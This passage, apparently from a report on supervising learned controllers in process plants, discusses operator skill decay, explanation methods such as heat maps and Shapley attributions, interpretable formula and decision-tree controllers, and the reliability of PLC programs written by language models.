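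A quality predictor that reports a suspicious bolt is on the safer side of this boundary. A learned policy is on the other side, even if it only recommends valve settings, because it has already selected the action. An operator who approves each setting is still in the loop but no longer has to work out what to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict much about complex workplaces. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so researchers should study these workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find. The Berlin results give some support to this caution even within a simple simulation, because the aid that only offered a diagnosis misled as many students as the aids that also chose the repair. A plant's move from prediction to control is a reason to look closely at operators' skills,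 but not a basis for predicting how much skill they will lose.

### Forgetting a start-up procedure

Plant operators may go months without using a procedure they must carry out quickly and without mistakes. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, studied this problem with a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified gas and fresh water. Participants had to start up the plant by operating its valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time, while checking the level of one tank every 50 seconds.

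Three studies each involved 80 engineering students. In the first, students had three minutes to carry out the start-up, a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, they then had to choose between two further sets of four steps, depending on the temperature of a heater. In the third, they had to fit in a second short sequence whenever a tank became too full or too empty. Students had four minutes in the second and third studies. The results exclude students who did not produce enough purified gas by the end of their training.

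The students learned the start-up procedure in two hours and had to repeat it two weeks later without help. In between, three of the four groups in each study had a refresher of about half an hour, and the fourth had none. One group practised the procedure again, one was tested on carrying it out, and one went through the steps mentally.

All three refreshers reduced mistakes in all three tasks. Practice reduced them most, although research on learning from texts had suggested that a test strengthens memory more than further study. Frank and Kluge explain forgetting with a theory in which a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve as newer memories compete with it. On this theory, a refresher keeps the skill accessible, and an operator who seems to have lost it may recover it faster than a beginner could learn it.

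The refresher groups also had half an hour more training than the fourth group, which had no refresher, so comparing them with that group partly measures the benefit of extra training. The comparison between practice, testing and mental rehearsal is fairer. Two weeks is also too short to show how often a plant should repeat the exercise when its operators may need the fallback once in three years.

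Marina Klostermann, who led a review of skill decay in high-risk industries, says that even watching a video can bring skills back (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022). Less experienced staff benefit more from practical exercises than from going over the steps in their heads. This matters at a plant like Yokkaichi, where newer operators may never have learned the skills a video is meant to refresh.

*What should I do now?* tested short refreshers with people from the chemical industry, where refresher training is less well established than in aviation and shipping. In one study, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergency tasks in virtual reality and were tested three times. In the other, 45 participants practised teamwork in three sessions of a game during their normal work. The participants liked both exercises, and the results suggest that such training can counteract skill loss. The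 samples are small, and neither exercise involved taking over from an automatic controller.

Operators can lose skills even when the automation does not use a neural network. Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023) reports this for advanced process control, a conventional technique that many plants have used for decades.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a computer with little human direction. They argue that oversight wears down the abilities it requires, and that people who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of overseers, and regular practice of the underlying work. Most of their evidence concerns people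 who write text or code with language models. Plant operators have a physical process to look at, which overseers of AI agents often lack, but rotation and practice would suit control rooms too.

### Faults without a broken part

Every fault in AutoCAMS involved something broken in the life-support system, and the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. Participants could settle most cases from two to four readings. A learned policy, however, can go wrong while every valve, pump and sensor works properly, because the plant has entered a state its training did not cover. An operator who looks for a mechanical cause will then find none, and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

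Suppose the level in the water tank keeps rising although the policy has partly opened the valve. Scale may be restricting the flow through the valve, or the policy may be opening it too little. The operator can find out which by switching to manual, waiting until the level is steady, and opening the valve by a further 10 percent. If the valve is clean, outflow increases by 2 litres per second and the level falls by 6 centimetres in a minute. If scale has reduced the flow to 0.15 litres per second for each percent of opening, the level falls by only 4.5 centimetres. If the valve is clean and the sensor is sound, the policy is the most likely cause.

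People who are used to a highly automated aid tend to skip checks of this sort. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, some faults could be confirmed only by changing a setting and watching the effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs looked at most of the readings for these faults but often left out the change of setting, and did so more often than the other groups. The test on the tank also takes the policy out of service for several minutes, so an operator needs permission as well as skill to perform it.

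Training operators with simulated failures should also help them oversee learned components, but the Berlin experiments imply that the training must include each important kind of failure. An operator who has practised with a drifting sensor may still trust the policy during an unusual product change. Process engineers can search the simulator for situations in which the policy performs badly and use them to train operators. They have to repeat the search each time the policy is retrained.

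No search will find every failure. Bainbridge faced the same problem with conventional plants. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching operators general strategies instead of fixed responses. For a learned policy, one such strategy is to switch to the fallback first and look for the cause afterwards, if the fallback is safe in the plant's current state. This gives the operator more time, even if they never find out what the network did wrong.

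Bainbridge also argued that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even when another method would be more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the steps that led to it and find where the disagreement begins.

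## Explanations for factory inspectors and plant operators

Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that operators can follow. Operators can't follow a neural network's methods, but another program can explain the network's output afterwards, for example by listing the sensors that mattered most or marking the suspicious area of a picture in red. Such a post-hoc explanation is useful for supervision if it helps a person tell a right output from a wrong one in time to act. The best evidence that it can do this comes from product inspectors.

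### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers looked at images of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component, and approved or rejected each board. A model gave every board a score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but not how often.

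The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heat map, which coloured the area of the suspected defect. Workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board. Of the 56 who took part, 6 ran out of time and 2 approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), reports that 22 of these 48 saw only the score and 26 also saw the heat map, and that everyone could see a reference image of a faultless board.

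The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved every board would be right on 86 percent of them but have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
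| Model's correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Model's wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0, and did not slow workers down. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone.

The model was wrong on five boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers with the heat map correctly overruled it in 126 of 130 cases, and workers with only the score did so in 95 of 110. This difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only five images. Most of the improvement came from the other 195 boards, on which the model was right. Workers with only the score wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these, and workers with the heat map on about 3.

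Defects were also more common than in normal production, and the task was short, so the experiment can't show how well inspectors would use the heat map after months of checking boards with almost no defects. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens, although according to the preprint, the funders had no control over the design or analysis.

### What the colours mean

The model behind the score learned from 200 other images, all of faultless boards, so nobody had to collect examples of defects. It compares each new image with these, using a measure of similarity based on patterns as well as single pixels. The heat map shows the same comparison for each part of the image. Blue areas look like the faultless boards, and yellow or red areas differ from them. A worker who sees a red patch can look at the same place on the reference image and decide whether the difference matters.

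In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lung lesion. Their heat map came from GradCAM. The network that assessed the X-rays produces grids of numbers, and each grid records how strongly some pattern appears at different places in the image. GradCAM weights each grid by how strongly it affects the output, adds the grids up and lays the result over the X-ray. A bright area marks a part of the image that influenced the network, whether or not it contains a lesion.

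The heat map raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but radiologists with and without it found the same share of lesions, 90.4 percent. Those with the heat map followed 82.1 percent of the model's correct outputs, compared with 72.4 percent for those without it, but overruled fewer of its wrong outputs, 50.8 percent compared with 57.7. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in overruling, which also depends on five images. They conclude that explanations generally help experts overrule a model when it is wrong, but only the results for the factory workers fit that conclusion.

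One possible reason is that faultless boards of the same type look almost identical, while healthy chests vary, so the radiologists had no reference image that could settle a diagnosis. Expert knowledge may also have mattered less in the factory than one might expect. The heat map still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when the researchers repeated the circuit-board task online with people who had no factory experience.

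### Highlights in the wrong place

A heat map draws people's attention to part of an image, which is a problem if the fault is somewhere else. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at images of moulds and decided whether any of the bars were faulty. They saw a simulated model's verdict on each mould, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand to control the errors.

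The boxes made decisions faster and helped when they were in the right place. When the model correctly reported a fault but the box marked an intact chocolate bar, participants were more likely to miss the real fault than if they had seen only the verdict. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often, though individuals differed a lot. By contrast, many students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment looked at the evidence against a wrong diagnosis without noticing it.

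Similar errors occur with real images. Müller and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to miss cancer elsewhere in the image. They also note that different methods of explaining the same image classifier can highlight very different areas. An explanation can therefore be wrong even when the model is right, and the person looking at it cannot easily tell.

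Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which more than 1,500 participants accepted a model's answers more often when they saw explanations, even if the answers were wrong. This is a form of automation bias. According to the same review, the results of such studies are often inconsistent. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier medical experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because the participants had also seen deliberately biased models and trusted the explanations less.

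### A Shapley attribution for two sensors

Engineers often use Shapley attributions, which come from game theory, to explain models that work with sensor readings. These models, such as one that controls a valve, have no image to highlight. *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020) explains that Shapley attributions divide the difference between the model's current output and its average output among the inputs.

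Suppose a policy sets the water tank's valve using two sensors, one for the level and one for the inflow. On average it opens the valve to 50 percent, but when the level is 2 centimetres too high and the inflow is 12 litres per second, it opens the valve to 70 percent. The attribution has to divide the extra 20 percentage points between the two readings.

A program calculates what the policy would do on average if only some of the present readings were available. To leave out the inflow, for example, it keeps the present level reading, inserts inflow values from many past records and averages the resulting commands.

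| Present readings kept | Average valve command |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Level only | 54% |
| Inflow only | 60% |
| Both | 70% |

If the program adds the level first, the level accounts for 4 points and the inflow for the other 16. If it adds the inflow first, each accounts for 10. The Shapley attribution is the average over both orders:

level: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points

inflow: (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 points

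The two contributions add up to 20, and a screen could show them beside the valve position. With d inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

in the form given by *FastSHAP* (2021), a paper on faster estimates. The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs in S is |S|, v(S) is the average output when the program keeps only the readings in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

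### The cost for a small controller

Two inputs have four subsets, including the empty one. Ten inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. If the program averages over 100 past records for each subset, it must run a ten-input network about 102,400 times to explain one command. On a controller that takes 0.1 milliseconds per run, this takes about ten seconds. A policy that issues a command every 10 milliseconds will issue about 1,000 more in that time.

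*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that the difficulty of the calculation depends on the type of model and on assumptions about the data. For a simple linear formula with independent inputs, the contribution of each input is its coefficient times its distance from the average. For neural networks, programs usually estimate the values. *Shap-CAM* (2022), which uses Shapley values for heat maps, adds the inputs in a random sample of orders. With 100 random orders and one past record for each, the ten-input policy needs 1,100 runs, which still take 0.11 seconds, or 11 control cycles. Repeating the calculation for the same command may give slightly different numbers.

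The controller therefore shouldn't compute explanations during its cycle. It can save the readings and the command so that another computer can explain them when somebody asks. An operator who has five minutes before the tank reaches its float switch can wait ten seconds for an answer, but on the levitating platform any explanation comes too late to prevent damage.

Choosing realistic values for the missing readings is a problem that faster hardware does not solve. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, A and B, which always agree, and the policy uses only A. The present reading raises the valve command from 50 to 60 percent. One option is to draw the readings of A and B independently from past records. The program then correctly attributes all 10 points to A, but it also runs the network on readings where the sensors disagree. Some networks respond strangely to combinations that never occur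 in the plant, and the explanation then includes these responses.

The other option is to use only past records that match the readings the program keeps. Every record with B's present reading also has A's present reading, so keeping B alone also gives an average command of 60 percent. A and B then get 5 points each, although the policy ignores B. An operator who sees this may believe that the policy checks one sensor against the other, and worry less about a fault in A.

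### What an operator asks

*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) discusses what people in a process plant need from an explanation. Most of the researchers worked at ABB, which makes automation equipment. They base their account of these users on experience in industrial projects, and present their conclusions as theses that still need testing.

An operator wants to know whether the output is right and what to do about it, and often has little time. Process engineers usually have more time and more theoretical knowledge, so they can study a model's general behaviour. Kotriwala and colleagues expect explanations of individual outputs to matter more for operators. The tank's attribution, "inflow 13, level 7", explains a single output, but it doesn't tell the operator whether 70 percent is too far open or whether to switch to manual.

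Pereira and colleagues see the same gap in a system that estimates workers' fatigue from wearable sensors. The system identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. Its dashboard shows a continuous fatigue score but does not turn this into an instruction that a worker or scheduler can follow.

Kotriwala and colleagues distinguish the time a computer needs to produce an explanation from the time a person needs to understand it. In 2021 they knew of only one publication on explanation methods that had measured how long people took. They suggest a brief explanation that users can expand, or one whose detail depends on the situation. More detail is not always better. In an experiment they cite, people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Similar cases from the plant's past might be easier to understand than a list of each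 input's contribution, but the researchers knew of no method that could provide such explanations for several signals changing over time.

They also assume that learned components mostly advise people, who then decide. At Yokkaichi the learned policy moves the valves itself, so operators have to judge whether to leave it in control.

### Causes that take time to show

An inspector can check a still image by eye because the evidence is in front of them. An operator may have to wait to find out whether a valve command was right, and other variables can change the result in the meantime. For example, opening a valve to 70 percent may look excessive but be sensible because more water is on its way. The survey *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems* found that research on explanations in manufacturing concentrates on maintenance and fault diagnosis and rarely covers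 process control.

One way to deal with delay is to explain a command by its expected results. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a policy for a simulated system of four tanks. Two pumps supply the water, the upper tanks drain into the lower ones, and the policy has to hold the lower tanks' levels. A user asks a question in ordinary words, and language models choose a suitable method and explain the resulting graph. The answer may show which readings influenced the command, what rewards should follow and when, or what would have happened with a different command.

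A user can also ask what a more cautious policy would have done. The program then replaces each command with

new command = previous new command + α · (original command − previous new command)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the policy opens a valve from 50 to 70 percent in one step and α is 0.5, the cautious version goes to 60, then 65, then 67.5. The program simulates both versions and compares the results.

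Kim and colleagues report that their system matched questions to the right method in 96.7 percent of cases. That figure doesn't measure whether the answers help operators judge the policy. The forecasts also depend on the simulator, which may assume a clean valve when the real one is full of scale. But an operator can check a forecast against the actual level a minute later, and has no similar way to catch a wrong Shapley attribution.

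Engineers can use explanations without such time pressure. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) tests whether a learned controller for an industrial compressed-air system responds plausibly to carefully chosen situations, calculates how sensitive its commands are to small changes in the inputs, and computes Shapley attributions. For the water tank, engineers could do the first kind of test by raising the level in the policy's input one centimetre at a time and checking that the valve never closes further. This takes only a few runs of the network.

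### Help during simple faults and an alarm flood

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested support for operators on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in four groups with different aids. Two of the groups had prioritised alarms and procedures on screen, and one of these also had AI support that detected a fault early, named its possible consequences and listed the steps for recovery. The analysis included 21 people from each of these two groups.

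In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. People with the AI support reacted and recovered faster in both scenarios and triggered fewer alarms, although their rate of outright failure did not differ significantly.

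In a harder scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes. Here the only significant effect of the AI support was that participants acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms seemed to help more, because fewer participants failed with it than without it. But that comparison covered about 30 measurements, so one or two significant differences could be due to chance.

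Amazu and colleagues tested the early warning, the consequences and the instructions together, so their results can't show how much the explanation contributed. The results suggest that people can use this kind of help within minutes when a fault is simple, but that it is no substitute for reducing the number of alarms in a crisis.

The evidence favours explanations for visual inspectors who decide in seconds, provided that the highlighted area is usually the right one and the inspector can compare the product with a faultless one. The evidence is much weaker for operators who have to judge a learned policy, and official guidance leaves open whether explanation tools are adequate in plants. A simulator test could show whether forecasts of each valve movement help the operators at Yokkaichi, if only half of them saw the forecasts.

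## Controllers written in a form that engineers can read

When a network is explained post hoc, it still controls the plant. The alternative is to have a learning algorithm search for a formula, a few rules or a short program that a process engineer can check before it runs. The small network for the water tank had 1,441 parameters, whereas a learned formula for a chemical reactor, published by two researchers at Siemens, has five variables and constants.

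### Breeding a formula for a reactor

The Chylla-Haase reactor is a standard test problem in process control. It is a stirred tank in which small molecules (monomer) join into long chains (polymer) and release heat. A jacket around the tank warms or cools it. The controller has to hold the temperature steady even when raw materials, products and the weather vary. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) uses a simulation of this reactor that Siemens supplies as a template for its distributed control system.

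They left the reactor's PID loop in place, for reasons of safety and acceptance. Normally the loop's set point is the temperature the operator wants. The learned formula sits between the two and may give the loop a different set point from moment to moment. To find it, they used genetic programming, which breeds formulas roughly as a farmer breeds cattle:

1. They recorded 100 simulated batches and changed the loop's set point once in each, at a random time. Ordinary records would not have shown the effect of such a change, because the set point had always stayed constant.
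2. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the next 100 seconds in the reactor from the previous 100. This network serves only as a practice plant and never goes into the controller.
3. A program generated 500 random formulas from the four arithmetic operations, the measurements, and older values of up to 50 seconds ago.
4. It let each formula control the practice plant for 100 seconds from 100 different starting states. The penalty was the squared difference between the actual and the intended temperature.
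5. It combined and altered the better formulas, added new random ones, and repeated the scoring for 100 generations.
6. It kept the best formula at each level of complexity, and the engineers chose one.

The search used a model because it required about 50 million predicted steps of ten seconds each, which would have taken nearly 16 years on the reactor itself.

Combining two formulas means exchanging parts of them. Suppose that S is the intended temperature, T the present one and T₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds ago, and that two candidates are

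[S + (S − T)] − 5 and S − (T − T₃₀).

Suppose the program starts with the formulas [S + (S − T)] − 5 and S − (T − T₃₀). If it swaps the bracketed part of the first with the leading S of the second, the offspring are S − 5 and [S + (S − T)] − (T − T₃₀). Formulas that control the practice plant well are more likely to have offspring, so useful parts spread to other formulas.

The method measures a formula's complexity by counting each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication as 1, a division as 2, and an if-then choice as 5 (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017, *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*). Engineers can change these weights if they find some operations harder to read than others. In the reactor study, the penalty fell as the formulas grew more complex, but hardly fell further once complexity reached about 10. After talking to process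 experts, Hein and Labisch chose a formula with a complexity of 9.

### Reading it term by term

The published formula uses rescaled temperatures. Converted back to kelvin, it is

set point for the PID loop = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.47

The first term is the intended temperature, as before. The second raises the set point by one kelvin for every kelvin that the reactor is too cold. The third lowers it by as much as the reactor has warmed in the past 30 seconds, so it acts as a brake, like the derivative term of a PID loop. The last subtracts a constant 6.47 kelvin. The code around the formula keeps the result between 352 and 365 K.

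Suppose the operator wants 358 K, and the reactor has warmed from 337 to 340 K in 30 seconds. The formula gives 366.5 K, which the code cuts to 365 K, and the loop heats strongly. When the reactor has warmed from 353 to 356 K, the formula gives 350.5 K, which the code raises to 352 K. The loop starts to cool while the reactor is still 2 K short of the target, which prevents overshoot.

An engineer can also see what the formula leaves out. It doesn't use the simulation's estimate of how easily heat passes from the reactor to the jacket, which changes as deposits build up on the wall. Someone who knows how fast the deposits grow can ask for a test with a dirty wall. Finding out that a neural network ignores one of its inputs takes more work.

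The constant deserves a question too. In the simulated batch at 358 K, the set point stayed near its minimum of 352 for several minutes while the reactor remained close to 358. The loop evidently couldn't bring the reactor down to its set point in that time, so a set point several kelvin too low gave about the right temperature. But suppose that the reaction slows down, or that someone improves the tuning, and the loop does bring the reactor to its set point. Once the temperature is steady, T equals both T₃₀ and the set point, so

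T = S + (S − T) − 6.47, which gives T = S − 3.2.

The reactor settles at 354.8 K instead of 358 K, and the formula has no integral term to correct the error. The PID loop alone would have reached 358 K. Each term looks sensible, but the formula as a whole compensates for a weakness in the loop beneath it, which an engineer can notice only by analysing the two together.

Compared with the PID loop at a constant set point, the formula reduced the deviation from the intended temperature in four simulated batches by 0.3 percent at 352 K, 33.5 percent at 358 K, 37.7 percent at 362 K and 30.1 percent at 365 K. The reduction at 352 K was small because the set point was not allowed to go any lower. Hein and Labisch did not test whether better tuning or a lower constant set point would have achieved as much. They write that process experts can fully understand the code, but they did not test this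 with any experts. A real plant would need additional safety logic and a way to switch between manual and automatic operation.

### Formulas against networks

A formula has far fewer numbers to adjust than a neural network, so it might control worse. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) compared the two in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, using a common exercise in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. Every method used the same 10,000 recorded steps. The learning methods trained or selected their policies on a neural model of the cart, and the researchers then tested the policies on the simulator that had produced the records. They scored each policy by a penalty, with lower being better.

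| Controller | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PID, tuned by hand | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Formulas from genetic programming | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Neural policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural estimate of future rewards | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| New search for the best moves at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The search at every step did best on the learned model but much worse on the simulator, because it found moves that worked only because of the model's errors. The neural policy had a milder form of the same problem. Similarly, in the 2017 paper, a neural policy balanced the pole slightly better than the formulas on the model, but the typical formula with a complexity of 11 or more beat it on the simulator. That network would have a complexity of 2,471 in the same notation. A short formula is less able to fit a model's errors. These were small networks on test problems, so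 the results don't show that formulas generally control as well as networks.

Engineers can also compare a formula with a textbook design. One of the learned formulas for the cart was

force = 6.98 · angle + 2 · angular speed + position + 0.94 · speed.

A standard method for linear systems gave larger coefficients, but the ratio between the first two was similar, at 3.8 compared with 3.5, which would reassure a control engineer.

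The team also built a physical cart from cheap parts. A person drove it with a game pad to produce about 17,000 recorded steps, and the first formula learned from them kept the pole upright. That formula is harder to defend, even though it has only four terms, because one of them divides an earlier angle by 0.65 plus an earlier angular speed. The term becomes enormous as that speed approaches −0.65 and changes sign when the speed passes that value. A reader can spot the danger at once but still has to work out whether the pole can ever move that fast, and cannot tell from the formula why dividing by a speed should help.

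Formulas get longer when there is more to control. The 2017 paper includes an artificial benchmark that imitates the difficulties of industrial plants, with three settings to adjust and six measurements. The policy may use the past 30 values of each measurement, which makes 180 inputs. Policies with a total complexity of 21 to 29 for the three settings contain terms such as the value of one setting three steps ago. Ten independent searches often arrived at the same combinations, which suggests that they matter. An engineer can calculate such a policy's output by hand, but explaining it is harder. A cooling plant with twelve settings, like those in the Trane tests, would need twelve formulas that someone has to understand together.

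### Copying a network into a tree

Another way to get a readable controller is to train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree. A tree for the water tank might check whether the level is above 1.6 metres, then whether the inflow is above 12 litres per second, and end in an instruction such as "open the valve by 3 percent".

A tree fitted only to records of the network at work makes small mistakes, which lead the tank into situations that the network never got into, so the records don't show what the network would do there. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy. The tree controls the simulated plant. The program then looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these answers to the training data, and fits a new tree.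 It repeats this process several times.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) refined this procedure into VIPER, which produces trees small enough for a verification program to check. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake does more harm. *MAVIPER* (2022) explains that the weight is the expected total reward if the network continues as usual, minus the expected total after the worst possible action. With the tank half full, these totals might be −10 and −12, a difference of 2. Just below the float switch, they might be −20 and −420, a difference of 400. The second situation then counts 200 times as much, so the tree uses its few branches for the situations where a mistake does the most harm.

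The simplest measure of faithfulness is the share of situations in which the tree and the network choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calculates it from 20,000 decisions that were not used to fit the tree. A tree with a high share can still be dangerous. If it agrees with the tank's network 99 percent of the time, the remaining 1 percent may be harmless differences when the level is near the middle of the tank, or it may include every case in which the tank is about to overflow. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) therefore builds trees to earn a high total reward rather than to match the network's actions.

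Whether the tree or the network runs in the plant also matters. If engineers install the tree, they can test it and prove things about it directly, and how closely it matches the network no longer matters much. If they install the network and keep the tree as an explanation, a proof about the tree doesn't cover the situations where the two differ.

Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and smaller networks. On simple control tasks, the copies nearly always performed as well as the originals, but on simulated robots and video games they did worse on average. Hein and colleagues got similar results when they fitted formulas to a network's actions. This worked on the easiest of their three test problems and failed completely on the industrial one, where a direct search for formulas succeeded. *Kozax* (2025) favours searching directly because a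 copy depends on the quality of the original and can lose information.

Trees can also become too long to read. In the 2026 study, trees with at most 15 questions in a row contained about 1,800 questions in total, and trees with up to 20 in a row contained about 4,200. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between following a single decision, which takes at most 15 steps in the smaller trees, and reading the whole policy. An operator who wants to know why the valve has just opened needs to follow one decision, while an engineer who has to approve the controller needs to read the whole policy. The researchers estimate both kinds of effort from calculation time and program size, without testing human readers.

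Controllers that aren't networks can also be copied into a readable form. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, copied a predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor into a decision tree whose branches end in short formulas instead of fixed actions. The copy controlled the reactor about as well as the original.

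### Short programs for rolling steel

Recent work also uses language models to write the candidate programs. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), the language model proposes a program and a separate procedure tunes its numbers. The resulting policies were all shorter than 35 lines. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* instead starts from a written recipe for a polymerization reactor and learns only the numbers in it, while PID loops continue to control the temperature.

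In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write controllers for hot steel rolling. A slab passes between rollers up to 25 times, and before each pass the controller chooses how much thinner to make it, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model wrote a short Python program, a simulator tested it in eight situations, and the language model used the detailed results to improve the program. The team ran 52 separate searches of this kind.

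The best controller from these searches missed the target temperature by an average of 7.7 kelvin in 81 test cases, while a simple controller the researchers had written by hand missed it by 38.8. But the best controller exceeded the limits on rolling force or torque 13 times, compared with 4 times for the simple one, because the score penalized violations but did not rule them out.

The team also used automated checks to prove key safety properties for 174 generated controllers. But the best controller stalled under conditions outside the usual range and never finished the slab. Many safety properties hold even when a controller does nothing, and none of those proved required it to make progress, so the proofs did not reveal the problem.

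No controller in this research seems to have run in a working plant. The reactor formula and the rolling controllers ran only on simulators, and the cart with the pole is a demonstrator. Readable policies therefore have no operating record comparable to the four years at Yokkaichi.

### PLC programs written by language models

A language model can also write an ordinary PLC program from a description in words. The machine then contains no neural network, and engineers can read, test and formally verify the program like any other. But they have to review code that nobody on the team has thought through.

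Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 small programming tasks. They ran each program and a correct reference program on the same inputs and compared all outputs after every pass. Across four ways of using the models, 84 percent of the programs compiled, meaning the PLC software could translate them into a working form, but only 72 percent behaved correctly. When the models wrote the programs directly, 87 percent were correct for tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, compared with 49 percent for tasks whose reference program had more than 80.

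Such code can look plausible even when it is faulty. One program had to shift four stored values along by one place and put a new value in the first. It copied the new value into the first place, then the first into the second, and so on, so the new value filled all four. It should have started at the far end. A later reset cleared all the values, so the final output was right again. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth pass would have missed 34.

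The team raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 percent by having a model write several versions of each program, repair those that did not compile, and choose among them using tests it had written beforehand.

A reference program shows whether the outputs are right, but not what they do to a machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects the generated programs to simulated grippers, lifts and conveyors, and tests 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. It counts completed tasks and safety violations separately. Programs written by GPT-5.5 in a single attempt completed 84 percent of the easy cases and 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard cases, they broke a safety rule in 32 percent of the runs that handled material and 65 percent of those that moved machinery. The researchers have not compared the simulated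 equipment with real machines, so these rates may differ in a factory.

A typical faulty program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The steps are in the right order and the code is easy to read, but if the gripper takes longer than usual to close, even within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the part. To catch this, a reviewer has to know how much the closing time varies, which is in the machine's documentation or a technician's memory but not in the code.

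Four procedures that add automatic checks and repairs brought no consistent improvement. In one case, a language model wrote both a program for putting a part on a receiver and the conditions for checking that program. The program waited for the receiver's sensor to confirm the part before opening the gripper, but the sensor could confirm the part only after the gripper had let go, so the machine waited forever. The program passed its checks because they contained the same misunderstanding. A programmer comparing the program with the checks would have found that they matched, but a technician who knew the station could have seen the mistake in either one.

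## Process experts in the development of learned components

A technician who knows a gripper station can clear up a misunderstanding about its sensor before anyone writes a program. Leins and Kaspersen recommended involving experts from several disciplines throughout development to get this kind of help. In industrial control, machine teaching turns their recommendation into a procedure. People who know the process divide the task into parts, set the goals and decide what the learning algorithm practises. The algorithm then learns the detailed rule.

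### Teaching a rock crusher

Microsoft offered machine teaching through its Project Bonsai service. It bought the start-up behind the service in June 2018, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Acquires AI Specialist Bonsai* (2018), and released a public preview in 2020, as VentureBeat reported.

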